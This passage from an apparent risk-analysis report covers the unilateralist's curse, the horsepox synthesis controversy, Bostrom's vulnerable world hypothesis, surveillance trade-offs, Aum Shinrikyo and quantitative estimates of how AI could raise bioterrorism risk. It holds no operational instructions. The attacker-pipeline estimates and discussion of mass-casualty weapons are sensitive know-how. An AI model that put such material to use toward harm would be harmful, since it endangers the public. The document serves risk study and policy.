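Lewis and colleagues attribute their results to two opposing tendencies. People often trigger an event as soon as it looks slightly better than the alternative, even when others might know more. But they also dislike being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad outcome, so they sometimes don't trigger an event that looks desirable. The first tendency is usually stronger, so people act too often. Fear of responsibility reduced this problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

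The box game shows roughly how large this effect can be. In Baldava's reconstruction, raising the reward from one cent to a dollar makes people require another 4.4 percentage points of confidence. The ideal threshold stays the same because it depends on probabilities, not the reward. With the larger reward, people in a group of three require about 80 per cent confidence, slightly more than the ideal 75, and wrongly open B 16 per cent of the time. In a group of forty, they require 81 per cent and still wrongly open it almost 90 per cent of the time.

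Fear of responsibility may therefore help while only a handful of developers can release a dangerous system, but it will not grow quickly enough to offset a much larger number of developers. It also discourages good actions as well as bad ones.

Political leaders may behave similarly. In Patrick Hulme's model, summarised by Kevin Lewis (2025) in *Interdependence*, American presidents often undertake smaller interventions alone but risk full-scale war only with formal authorisation, which makes lawmakers share the blame for a defeat. If the same holds for AI, a government might hesitate to approve an obviously major step alone but take many smaller risks without consulting anyone.

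This creates a problem for voting, which spreads responsibility as well as combining information. In *Moral transgressions by groups*, Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser (2021) asked groups of three to vote on a moral transgression. People voted for it more often when it needed more votes to pass. The effect remained among votes that decided the outcome, so people were not just relying on others to supply the votes. They felt less guilty because they shared the decision. A committee that approves AI releases could be better informed than any one developer and still accept a risk that each member would have refused alone.

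### The horsepox case

Lewis and colleagues use the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, as a real example. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), a team led by the virologist David Evans at the University of Alberta did the work in 2016. The pharmaceutical company Tonix funded it, hoping to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Two leading journals rejected the paper before PLOS One published it in January 2018. Only one team had to decide that the synthesis was worthwhile. In *Horsepox synthesis*, Gregory Lewis (2018) asked whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse.

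Experts disagreed about both the harm and the benefit of synthesizing horsepox. Koblentz argued in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* that the scientific case for a horsepox-based vaccine was weak, that the commercial case was weaker, and that the research could help somebody recreate smallpox. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall judged in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* that such work would remain technically difficult even after publication, which would limit misuse by some malicious actors. Noyce and Evans, who had done the experiments, responded to the criticism in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*. Informed people can evidently reach very different estimates of the same project, though a company that hopes to sell a vaccine is not a purely altruistic actor.

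Better information might have prevented the synthesis. KPBS (2018) reports that Seth Lederman, the Tonix executive behind the project, would not have wanted the synthesis if he had known that a natural sample was obtainable. In that case, a conversation with somebody who knew about the sample would have been enough, without a vote or prohibition.

The case also shows why it can be hard to interpret others' inaction. Other laboratories had not published a horsepox synthesis, but some may have lacked the money or interest. Only those that had considered the project and rejected it provided evidence against it. The journals' rejections were easier to observe, but journals reject papers for many reasons. An AI developer faces the same difficulty when no competitor has released a certain capability, because competitors may have judged it too dangerous or may not have built it yet.

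Talking about the danger can also do harm. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) describes how media coverage of the published methods spelled out their implications and so spread potentially harmful information further. It recommends better screening of DNA orders, because screening at the time did not cover most of the firms that make DNA. Better screening would restrain a laboratory however it judged the risk.

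Public criticism did not prevent a similar project either. In January 2020, Tonix announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. Koblentz (2020) observed in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that hardly anybody seemed to notice. Koblentz had argued in the earlier article that an independent group should weigh the risks and benefits of such work before it begins. That review would not depend on critics noticing each project.

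### How much enforcement a good decision can replace

In the example of the fifteen actors, a vote can replace much of the enforcement. Suppose a regime must hold the chance of a given bad action to 1 per cent. If each actor follows its own impression, the regime must stop 99.7 per cent of attempts. If the actors vote and respect the result, the regime needs to stop only 42 per cent, because an attempt occurs only when the majority is mistaken.

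Relying on developers to reason about one another in private would lower the required stopping rate much less. The rate would be 98.2 per cent if the fifteen rational actors kept the restraint they show without a regime, but the regime would weaken that restraint. Because the regime may have stopped other attempts, the lack of a success is weaker evidence that the other actors disapproved. In the model, rational actors who know the stopping rate would try more often and completely offset any rate up to about 85 per cent, leaving the chance of the bad action at 43 per cent. At higher rates they would act on every favourable impression, and the required rate would return to 99.7 per cent. This assumes that an actor loses nothing when an attempt fails. A fine for trying would preserve some of the restraint.

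The design of the vote also matters. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) shows that if jurors can communicate before voting, or if a split jury leads to a mistrial, it can be rational for them to vote honestly. A unanimity rule then produces fewer errors than any alternative. In the experiments Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe report in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, majority rule with a right of veto did better than plain unanimity. It let members express mild disapproval without blocking the decision. For AI, this suggests that developers should exchange test results before voting on a release and keep the veto for serious objections. The experiments also suggest that how organisers describe the veto to members may affect the outcome.

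It is much less certain that companies and states would behave like the people in these experiments. A dollar is a small stake, and a policymaker or AI researcher who responds to a scenario does not face the consequences. The players in the box game shared a goal and knew how reliable their hints were. Developers usually lack such knowledge, and competition may give them a reason to go ahead despite doubts. But a company, unlike the players, can delay a release, consult outsiders and require several people to approve it.

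The auction evidence suggests that organisations can learn to allow for one another, but only with a lot of practice and clear feedback. A firm that bids too much for a contract will eventually see the loss in its accounts. But if a developer takes a one-in-a-hundred risk of catastrophe and nothing happens, it learns almost nothing about whether the decision was a mistake.

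## Easy nuclear weapons: when almost anyone could cause disaster

A vote can replace much of the enforcement when a few well-meaning actors share a decision, but not when billions of people could cause mass harm and a tiny share of them want to. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* explores the second situation through a thought experiment about nuclear weapons.

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the process behind reactors and bombs. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, arranged in a certain way, would have been enough.

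In this version of history, Szilard wants to keep the discovery secret, but other physicists are bound to make it too. Few will stop publishing if he gives no reason, and explaining the reason would spread the secret. Suppose he and Albert Einstein still manage to persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics. Universities close their physics departments, and the dismissed researchers wonder what the government is afraid of. Some work it out, and somebody tells a colleague or publishes the secret in protest. Even if no American talks, scientists abroad will make the same discovery.

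The government could try to remove the materials instead. Nobody could eliminate metal, but the police could confiscate glass and batteries. Broken glass would remain scattered for years, and some people would hide their batteries. Nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. The survivors would abandon other cities and live without glass or electricity. They would be under constant surveillance and face penalties as harsh as execution on the spot for possessing the wrong materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more.

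### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put a ball back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technological development continues, the devastation of civilization will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

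That condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. Finally, people and states have a wide range of motives, including those of the apocalyptic residual.

"Devastation" means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population (1.2 billion out of eight billion people), or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

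Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability, which differ in who could cause the devastation and why.

| Vulnerability | Who could cause devastation | Why they would | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Individuals or small groups | A few want to, whatever it costs them | Easy nuclear weapons |
| Type-2a | A few powerful actors, usually states | They have strong incentives | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker |
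| Type-2b | Very many people, each doing a little damage | Each gains slightly from it | Much worse global warming |
| Type-0 | Whoever uses the technology first | By accident, through a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

### Ease against destructiveness

A technology can create a Type-1 vulnerability by making either moderate destruction extremely easy or extreme destruction moderately easy. Bostrom illustrates this with two technologies that take the same effort. With "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive, so this might not quite count as a Type-1 vulnerability. With "moderately easy bio-doom", the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release. Bostrom thinks civilization would then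 probably last only a few years.

The two cases could have the same number of capable teams and the same share of malicious ones, but they differ in how many teams must succeed to reach the threshold of 1.2 billion deaths. One team with the pathogen is enough, while 12,000 small bombs would have to go off if each killed 100,000 people.

The definition of catastrophe matters here too. Sotos describes a 2013 model by Cooper in which each of ten billion people has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing a biological agent that kills about half the population. Humanity survives for an average of 8,000 years in this model, but ten billion people would produce about a thousand attacks a year at first, so the first would come within hours. That attack alone would be far worse than Bostrom's threshold. Extinction presumably takes so long because attacks become rarer as potential attackers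 die. With around 300,000 survivors, there would be one attack every thirty years or so, which leaves time for the population to recover.

### What a regime would have to stop

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 of the world's eight billion people, belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no punishment can deter. He bases this on a judgement about human diversity, not on a survey or a count of attackers.

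Suppose all 8,000 make one attempt in the same year, and each would succeed if nobody interfered. Bostrom expects that devastating civilization with easy nuclear weapons would take attacks on hundreds of cities. Three hundred is a reasonable figure, since 300 attacks that kill an average of four million people each would kill 1.2 billion. To keep the expected number of successes down to 300, a regime must stop about 96 per cent of attempts. If each attacker instead has a pathogen that can devastate civilization with one release, keeping the yearly risk below 1 per cent means stopping more than 99.9998 per cent of attempts, or missing at most about one in 800,000.

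| Attempts stopped | Average number of successes | Chance of at least 300 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| 96.25% | 300 | about 50% | practically 100% |
| 97% | 240 | 0.01% | practically 100% |
| 99.9% | 8 | practically none | 99.97% |
| 99.99% | 0.8 | practically none | 55% |
| 99.9999% | 0.008 | practically none | 0.8% |

When a catastrophe takes 300 successes, a small improvement in the regime can nearly eliminate the risk. If the regime stops 95 per cent of attempts, devastation is practically certain, but if it stops 97 per cent, devastation almost never happens, because with so many independent attempts the number of successes stays close to its average. When one success is enough, the risk falls more gradually. Each tenfold cut in the share of attempts that get through eventually cuts the risk about tenfold, and the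 regime needs several of these cuts before the risk becomes small.

A regime that stops 97 per cent of attempts would stay under the threshold, but it would still let attackers destroy about 240 cities and kill nearly a billion people. A government that would tolerate one destroyed city a year would need to stop almost 99.99 per cent of attempts.

The assumption that everyone attacks in the same year is also severe. If the same 8,000 people spread their attempts evenly over forty years, there would be 200 a year, and stopping 99.995 per cent of them would meet the 1 per cent standard for the pathogen. But attackers may not act independently. Bostrom expects that once somebody has used such a weapon, the idea will be on everybody's mind, so one success could soon bring many more attempts.

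Having fewer capable actors makes the task easier, but it can still be hard. Sotos imagines hospitals around the world employing a million people who write genetic programs for individual patients and package them in viruses. If any one of these people could end civilization, keeping the risk to 1 per cent over ten years would require each person's chance of doing so to stay below one in a billion per year. Sotos suspects that human nature makes this impossible. If one in a million would otherwise succeed each year, a nonproliferation regime would have to stop 99.9 per cent of these attempts to meet the same limit.

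### Why halving the number of attackers helps so little

An alternative is to reduce the number of people who want to attack, for example through better mental health care or efforts against extremism. Bostrom estimates that halving this group, the apocalyptic residual, would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Halving it prevents devastation only if the number of successful attacks needed to cause devastation lies between the new number of attackers and the old one. On a logarithmic scale, that gap is log10(2), or about 0.3 of a power of ten, while the number of attacks needed could lie anywhere in a range of several powers of ten.

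In Bostrom's illustration, a new weapon that lets an average person kill at least a million people may be roughly as likely to let them kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everybody. Reaching 1.2 billion deaths would then take 1,200, 120, 12, two or one successful attackers, respectively. Either 8,000 or 4,000 successful attackers would therefore devastate civilization in all five cases. Even in the mildest case, avoiding this would require cutting the number from 8,000 by more than 85 per cent. The estimate of 5 to 10 per cent is therefore generous if the residual is that large and nobody stops it.

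The argument assumes that governments don't know how destructive the weapon is. If a government knew that devastation would take 300 successful attacks and expected 500, halving the number of attackers would prevent it. The argument also assumes that policing is weak. If a regime stops 99.9999 per cent of 8,000 attempts with the pathogen, the yearly risk is about 0.8 per cent, and halving the number of attempts reduces it to 0.4 per cent. Reducing the residual is therefore worth much more when policing is effective, though it can't replace that policing.

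Screening helps more when only a small group of specialists can use the technology. If there are 20,000 specialists and one person in a million is malicious, there is a 2 per cent chance that the group contains a malicious person. Screening that catches half of such people reduces this to 1 per cent. The calculation is optimistic because someone who wants to end civilization may become a specialist to do so.

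American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens must already vet staff who have access to them. Bostrom sees two gaps in such rules. Without worldwide coordination, a bad actor can look for a country with laxer rules, and the rules still focus on samples of microorganisms although knowledge and technology are increasingly the greater concern. Having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of selling synthesis machines to anyone, could keep the number of capable actors small for longer.

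### Monitoring everybody

If nuclear weapons were easy to build from materials found everywhere, secrecy would fail because people would rediscover the method, and punishment wouldn't deter someone willing to die. Bostrom concludes that stabilising such a world would take extremely effective preventive policing, with people watched closely enough to catch anyone who starts preparing an attack.

In Bostrom's example of how this could work, everyone wears a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name) around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Wearers may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and people monitor the officers for abuse.

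The scheme would cost about $140 per person per year, or some $1.1 trillion for eight billion people, which Bostrom puts at less than 1 per cent of world output. It might save money by preventing ordinary crime. Part of the scheme has since become more realistic. AI systems have dramatically reduced the cost and labour of sustaining mass surveillance, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026).

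Telling real plots from false alarms may be harder than paying for the system. If the software wrongly flagged each person only once in ten years, it would still produce about 2.2 million false alarms a day. Eight thousand real plots a year are about 22 a day, so only one alarm in 100,000 would be genuine, and the officers would have to recognise nearly all of the genuine ones. Whether they could do so depends on the weapon. Bostrom notes that policing is easier if an attack takes a long time to prepare and the preparations are visible and don't resemble ordinary activities. Arranging glass, metal and a battery would be quick, hard to see and easy to mistake for an ordinary activity.

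Bostrom thinks that after losing a few great cities, people would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners.

If a single attack can kill billions, every state has to take part in stopping attacks. A country of eight million people would contain about eight of the 8,000 attackers. If it left them alone, catastrophe would be practically certain even if every other country stopped every attempt. Bostrom compares a state that refuses to take part, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. If devastation took 300 successful attacks, countries with almost 300 million people between them could refuse, provided that all other countries stopped every attempt and attackers didn't move to the countries that refused.

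Bostrom therefore argues that the most dangerous Type-1 technologies would require strong global governance as well as preventive policing. That governance could come from a treaty, or from a superpower dominant enough to impose such policing on everyone else in an emergency. The second option would meet Bostrom's requirement, though many people would reject it on other grounds.

Such a system would take many years to build, but the warning might come only hours or days before the first attack. Bostrom suggests building the capacity in advance and leaving most of it unused, and admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism".

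### When a few actors have strong incentives

A Type-2a vulnerability arises from the incentives of a few powerful actors, usually states. Bostrom imagines that navies could easily track missile submarines and that nobody could detect a missile launch in time to respond. Whichever nuclear power struck first would then destroy its rival and survive almost unharmed. Each side would have reason to attack simply because it feared the other was about to.

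Having few capable actors offers little safety here. If each of five states had a one-in-a-million chance per year of launching such a strike, the total annual risk would be five in a million. If fear raised each state's chance to 10 per cent, the total would be 41 per cent. The number of actors is the same, but the dangerous ones now include ordinary governments with ordinary motives.

Watching citizens doesn't address this, and Bostrom thinks it could make things worse, since strong control at home has historically helped states to tax, conscript and fight large wars. The outcome depends on whether the states can agree to give up the weapon and verify that the others have. It would also help if even a few of them became less hostile, because a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Changing the attitudes of a few governments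 is hard, but easier than reaching almost everyone in the apocalyptic residual.

An example of Type-2b is an action that saves each person a small part of their income but devastates civilization if half the world does it. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half the population. If people became twice as altruistic, so that it took 2 per cent instead of 1, this would prevent disaster only if the saving was between 1 and 2 per cent. States would need to agree on a rule, but they might not need constant surveillance to enforce it. Dangerous emissions, for example, build up slowly, so a government can penalise polluters afterwards.

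In a Type-0 case, disaster doesn't require recklessness or malice, because even well-coordinated actors would misjudge the danger and go ahead. More careful research might reveal the danger, but that helps only if less careful actors don't go ahead anyway.

### Whether to expect an easy weapon

The economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version of the paper in a 2018 blog post, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that guns, germs or computers let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, though people often warn of this. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person working alone can't kill more people than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, one of the philosophers behind the unilateralist's curse. Sandberg found that an index of weapons' lethality rose extremely fast up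 to the hydrogen bomb, but that nuclear weapons were no deadlier per dollar than an AK-47 rifle and that the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

This is a good reason to doubt that the world is moving steadily towards easy nuclear weapons, but it is weaker evidence against a sudden discovery. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, insisted as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nothing in the history of chemical explosives would have given him reason to think it would.

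Nielsen also calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity. Energy is not what makes nuclear weapons expensive, so the amount needed does not rule out a cheaper method. The fact that nature has never produced such a weapon by chance does not show that we are safe, because only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter arise by chance, and people who understand the physics can search for the dangerous ones.

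Nielsen describes an imaginary planet to show how a world could be vulnerable without anybody suspecting it. The planet has an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Ordinary fires can't burn there, so its inhabitants have hardly any concept of fire. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, and once someone learns enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, they could start a fire that spreads across the whole planet. Nielsen has done only basic checks on the chemistry. The example shows that such a vulnerability is conceivable, but not how likely one is on Earth.

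Nielsen's "Friendly World Hypothesis" is roughly the opposite of Bostrom's view. It holds that such a disaster is extremely unlikely even without stronger policing. Neither hypothesis can be tested in the usual way, because both concern technologies that nobody has invented yet. People therefore tend to rely on intuitions from their own field, and a physicist who has seen simple rules produce startling effects may be more worried than an economist.

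The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to treating invention as a blind draw. Technologies depend on one another, so researchers could map which ones lead to which and identify dangerous branches early enough for governments to act while the number of capable actors is still zero. But a detailed map of easy ways to cause mass destruction would also be useful to attackers, and its makers would face Szilard's dilemma. Nielsen warns that merely naming such a technology can sometimes bring it closer.

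### The danger of the remedy

Bostrom grants that universal surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. A captured world government could end political progress permanently, because no other state would be left to show that a better system is possible. Bostrom mentions these dangers only briefly, on the grounds that they are already well known. Hanson objects that anyone who looks for new and extreme benefits of strong governance should also look for new and extreme harms. He thinks existing institutions deal especially badly with extreme scenarios, and that rules designed for the worst case tend to be bad.

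Bostrom's argument for surveillance is conditional, though readers sometimes take him to be recommending it now. One commenter pointed this out in a discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay in defence of political liberty. Bostrom argues that surveillance would be necessary if one malicious person could start a pandemic that kills billions, and that the less likely this is, the weaker the reason for building it. Even the conditional claim is disputable, since very good vaccines or protective equipment might make the pathogen harmless. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* emphasises that where deterrence fails, society needs a working defence against each offensive technology. Sotos adds that there may be a long series of possible attacks, each requiring its own remedy.

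Better surveillance and lie detection could expose bioterrorists or people plotting a coup, but they could also allow a regime to entrench itself for an extremely long time, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) writes that the technology for observing people on an industrial scale is already in wide use. Ball imagines American agencies using it against protesters by matching anonymous social media accounts to commercial data that the agencies can legally buy.

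Several proposals try to keep the protection that surveillance offers while reducing its dangers. Bostrom suggests a system that operates only if several independent parties give permission, and that shows each official only what they need to know. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests using AI monitors and wiping their memories, so that no human ever sees most of the recordings. Nielsen would like researchers to work on "provably beneficial surveillance", with guarantees strong enough to preserve today's liberties. Nielsen is encouraged that most existing surveillance systems have little outside oversight or competition, because this means obvious improvements haven't been tried. Nielsen is also surprised by how little harm Apple and Google seem to have done with the information they hold, though this is only limited reassurance because neither company can arrest people.

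Surveillance may also create some of the attackers it is meant to stop. Ćirković points out that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group, and proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of it. This is called the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. The novel is not evidence that the effect is large. But if a regime stopped 99.9 per cent of attempts and tripled the number of people who make them, it would let through as many attacks as a regime that stopped 99.7 per cent and radicalised nobody. With easy nuclear weapons, that would still be far better than no regime. With a pathogen that could end civilization in a single release, neither regime would be enough, because each would let through about 24 attacks if there were 8,000 attempts before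 any radicalisation.

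## How many people would try, and how many could succeed

Bostrom's judgement that more than one person in a million would destroy civilization is hard to check, because very few people have tried anything like it. The best-documented case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect that wanted an apocalypse and had the money to try to start one.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Commonly cited estimates give Aum about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, perhaps 30,000 more in Russia, and assets of up to a billion dollars. According to Kallenborn and Ackerman's *Existential Terrorism* (2023), its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that Aum had to bring about the end of the world and that he would emerge as a new Christ. The sect turned to violence after failing to win election to the Japanese parliament. It sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a device for causing earthquakes.

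On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. Thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. An earlier sarin attack in Matsumoto had killed eight. Some lone gunmen have each killed more people than the two attacks combined.

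Aum's biological programme did even worse. The sect tried several times to produce agents such as anthrax, failed, and made sarin instead (Righetti, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, 2025). Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led the main study of these failures, *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). According to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, his team interviewed key members, including some on death row. Danzig's explanation, reported in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), was that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel".

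If Aum, a rich organisation with thousands of members, failed mainly because it lacked a practical skill, its failure is weaker evidence that people who have that skill or could learn it would fail, even if they worked alone. Biology has also become easier since then. Righetti reports the objection that many claims about the difficulty of laboratory work rest on cases from the 1980s and 1990s.

*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that senior American politicians and political scientists once predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. No attack on the scale they feared followed.

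### Who wants to end the world

The philosopher Émile Torres has argued for years that researchers study dangerous weapons too much and the people who might use them too little. *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compares two worlds. In one, almost everybody has access to many weapons that could destroy it. In the other, a quarter of the population can use the only such weapon. The second is still more dangerous if its inhabitants want to use the weapon and those of the first don't.

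*Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) distinguishes four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, starting an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. Aum's aim was closest to the third. A group's aim can rule out some weapons. Kallenborn and Ackerman mention RISE, a radical environmental group that wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. It would have had no use for a weapon that made the planet uninhabitable.

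Among eight billion people, Kallenborn and Ackerman consider it almost certain that at least a handful want to exterminate humanity, because of mental illness, personal trauma or private beliefs. Groups with this aim should be much rarer, since the members have to share it and few ideologies call for it. They identify three candidates:

- the belief that a corrupt world must be destroyed so that a better one can replace it;
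- a form of environmentalism that regards humanity as a disease;
- the philosophical view that ending all human life would be justified because it would end suffering (they know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted this one).

The people most likely to have the motive are individuals, but the ability usually requires a group, which offers some protection. An AI system that could replace the rest of the group would weaken that protection. In 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman judged it extremely unlikely that terrorists would cause existential harm in the near to medium term.

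Ćirković complains that Bostrom's apocalyptic residual has received little study even though the whole argument depends on it. He wants to know which experiences and characteristics lead people to join it, and calls for scholars of totalitarianism to work with technology forecasters and risk analysts. He also proposes efforts to deradicalise these people, which might gain time even if the efforts reached only some of them.

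### Estimates of the malicious share

Righetti has made one of the few attempts to quantify the malicious share, measured as the number of people in a million who would, in a given year, spend at least a month trying to turn a virus into a weapon for causing an epidemic.

One database lists thirteen people who pursued biological agents between 1993 and 2024, about half of whom had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). Perhaps two of these graduates might have chosen an agent that causes epidemics if they could have made one. Righetti uses this to derive a rate of about 0.01 such people per million STEM graduates per year. A comparison with plots to assassinate American presidents gives a rate of about 0.1. Multiplying the number of people with relevant extreme beliefs by the share of extremists who act violently gives a rate as low as 0.00002, while some forecasters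 in a survey gave answers as high as 100, which is five million times the lowest estimate.

Righetti estimates that 0.3 in every million people with a PhD in laboratory biology would make an attempt each year, compared with 0.03 per million STEM graduates and 0.01 per million others. If different people make the attempts each year, the rate for STEM graduates adds up to 1.2 per million over forty years, slightly above Bostrom's one in a million.

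The records probably understate how many people try. The police don't publicise every plot they stop, and nobody records the plans that people abandon. The United States has had about eight publicly known incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or one every three years. But some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually have such intentions. Interest in a method can also spread quickly. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, and media coverage of one biological attack might inspire others.

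Records probably overstate how often attempts succeed, because successes are easier to notice than failures. People who want to kill many others also don't always want contagious weapons, which could kill their own side too. Al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person, and COVID-19 doesn't seem to have changed their interests.

The most important uncertainty is why there have been so few attempts. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes this mostly to technical limits and argues that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. If that is right, easier methods would increase the number of people who try as well as the number who succeed. Easier methods would matter much less if most violent people don't want an epidemic.

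### From population to epidemic

An attacker must have a motive, decide to act, have the competence and resources, and avoid detection. The attack must then have the intended effect. Righetti multiplies estimates for these steps to calculate the yearly risk that one person, or a very small group, causes an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. The table uses Righetti's central estimates.

| | Laboratory biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
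|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of those able to overcome practical obstacles and avoid detection | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Capable actors | 19,500 | 52,000 | 52,000 |
| Share who would try each year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Expected attacks a year | 0.0059 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |
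| Expected epidemics a year, if one attack in five causes one | 0.0012 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |

About 220 million people can afford the attempt, but only some 124,000 are capable actors. Together they produce about one attack every 126 years and one epidemic every 630 years. Biologists with PhDs are less than 0.1 per cent of the people in the first row, but they account for about three quarters of the attacks.

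Suppose that AI raises the share of STEM graduates who can make the virus from 1 to 11 per cent and changes nothing else. The group would then have 572,000 capable actors instead of 52,000, an elevenfold increase. The total risk would only roughly triple, from 0.16 to 0.47 per cent a year, because the risk from the other groups would stay the same.

Righetti expects such a system to also help biologists and people without degrees, and twice as many non-biologists might try if success looked more likely. The improved skills alone would raise the yearly risk to about 0.7 per cent, and the extra attempts would bring it to 1.1 per cent.

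Righetti also ran simulations that allow for uncertainty in each step. In these, the AI system raises the number of capable actors from 89,000 to 981,000 and the yearly risk from 0.15 per cent (90 per cent range 0.02 to 1.4) to 1.05 per cent (0.15 to 12.75). Six experts and five highly rated forecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower median estimates of the risk, 0.1 per cent without the system and 0.6 per cent with it.

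At 1.05 per cent, a regime would need to stop only about 5 per cent of the remaining attacks to meet the standard of one catastrophe a century. In the first table of this report, 5,000 capable actors required a stopping rate of 99.98 per cent because r × a was one in a hundred, compared with roughly one in a hundred million here. A very large N is manageable if malice is rare enough. But at the upper end of Righetti's range, the regime would have to stop 93 per cent of attacks, and nobody can say with confidence which figure is closer to the truth.

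These epidemics are also much smaller than the catastrophes in Bostrom's argument. Righetti assumes an average of 2.5 million deaths, about one five-hundredth of Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

### Powerful actors and weak ones

Weak actors are numerous but likely to fail. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model the balance between numbers and ability. An attack requires several independent steps, and an actor's chance of success at each one rises with its power along an S-shaped curve. The number of actors falls with power according to a power law, so there are many weak actors and few strong ones. If x is an actor's power, s(x) its chance at each step and n the number of steps, the relative risk from actors of that power is

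x^(−α) × s(x)^n

where α determines how quickly the number of actors falls as power increases.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 weak actors for every powerful one. A weak actor has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at each step of an attack, and a powerful one has a 90 per cent chance. If everyone tries an attack with five steps, the weak actors together can expect 0.1 successes, compared with 0.59 for the powerful actor. With three steps, the weak actors can expect ten successes and the powerful actor 0.73. Sandberg and Nelson likewise find that the most likely culprit is a powerful actor, but that weak actors can quickly overtake powerful ones as the number of steps falls.

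They also find that when some steps are harder than others, the hardest one is the main limit. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that finding out whether a new organism will spread in the real world is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the steps before it. The answer depends mostly on the environment, so neither laboratory work nor an AI system could determine it from the organism alone. Only a malicious actor with great resources could do the necessary testing. Montague therefore wants governments to look for large secret programmes instead of restricting huge numbers of small actors.

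Righetti's attacker avoids this step by choosing a known virus and hoping that it spreads. Montague replies that we already have defences against known diseases. If smallpox returned, for example, doctors would already have vaccines, and officials would recognise the danger as soon as somebody diagnosed it. This is a strong objection to the idea that an amateur could end civilization, but a weaker one to the idea that an amateur could cause an epidemic with 10,000 deaths, since that many people could die before the defences worked.

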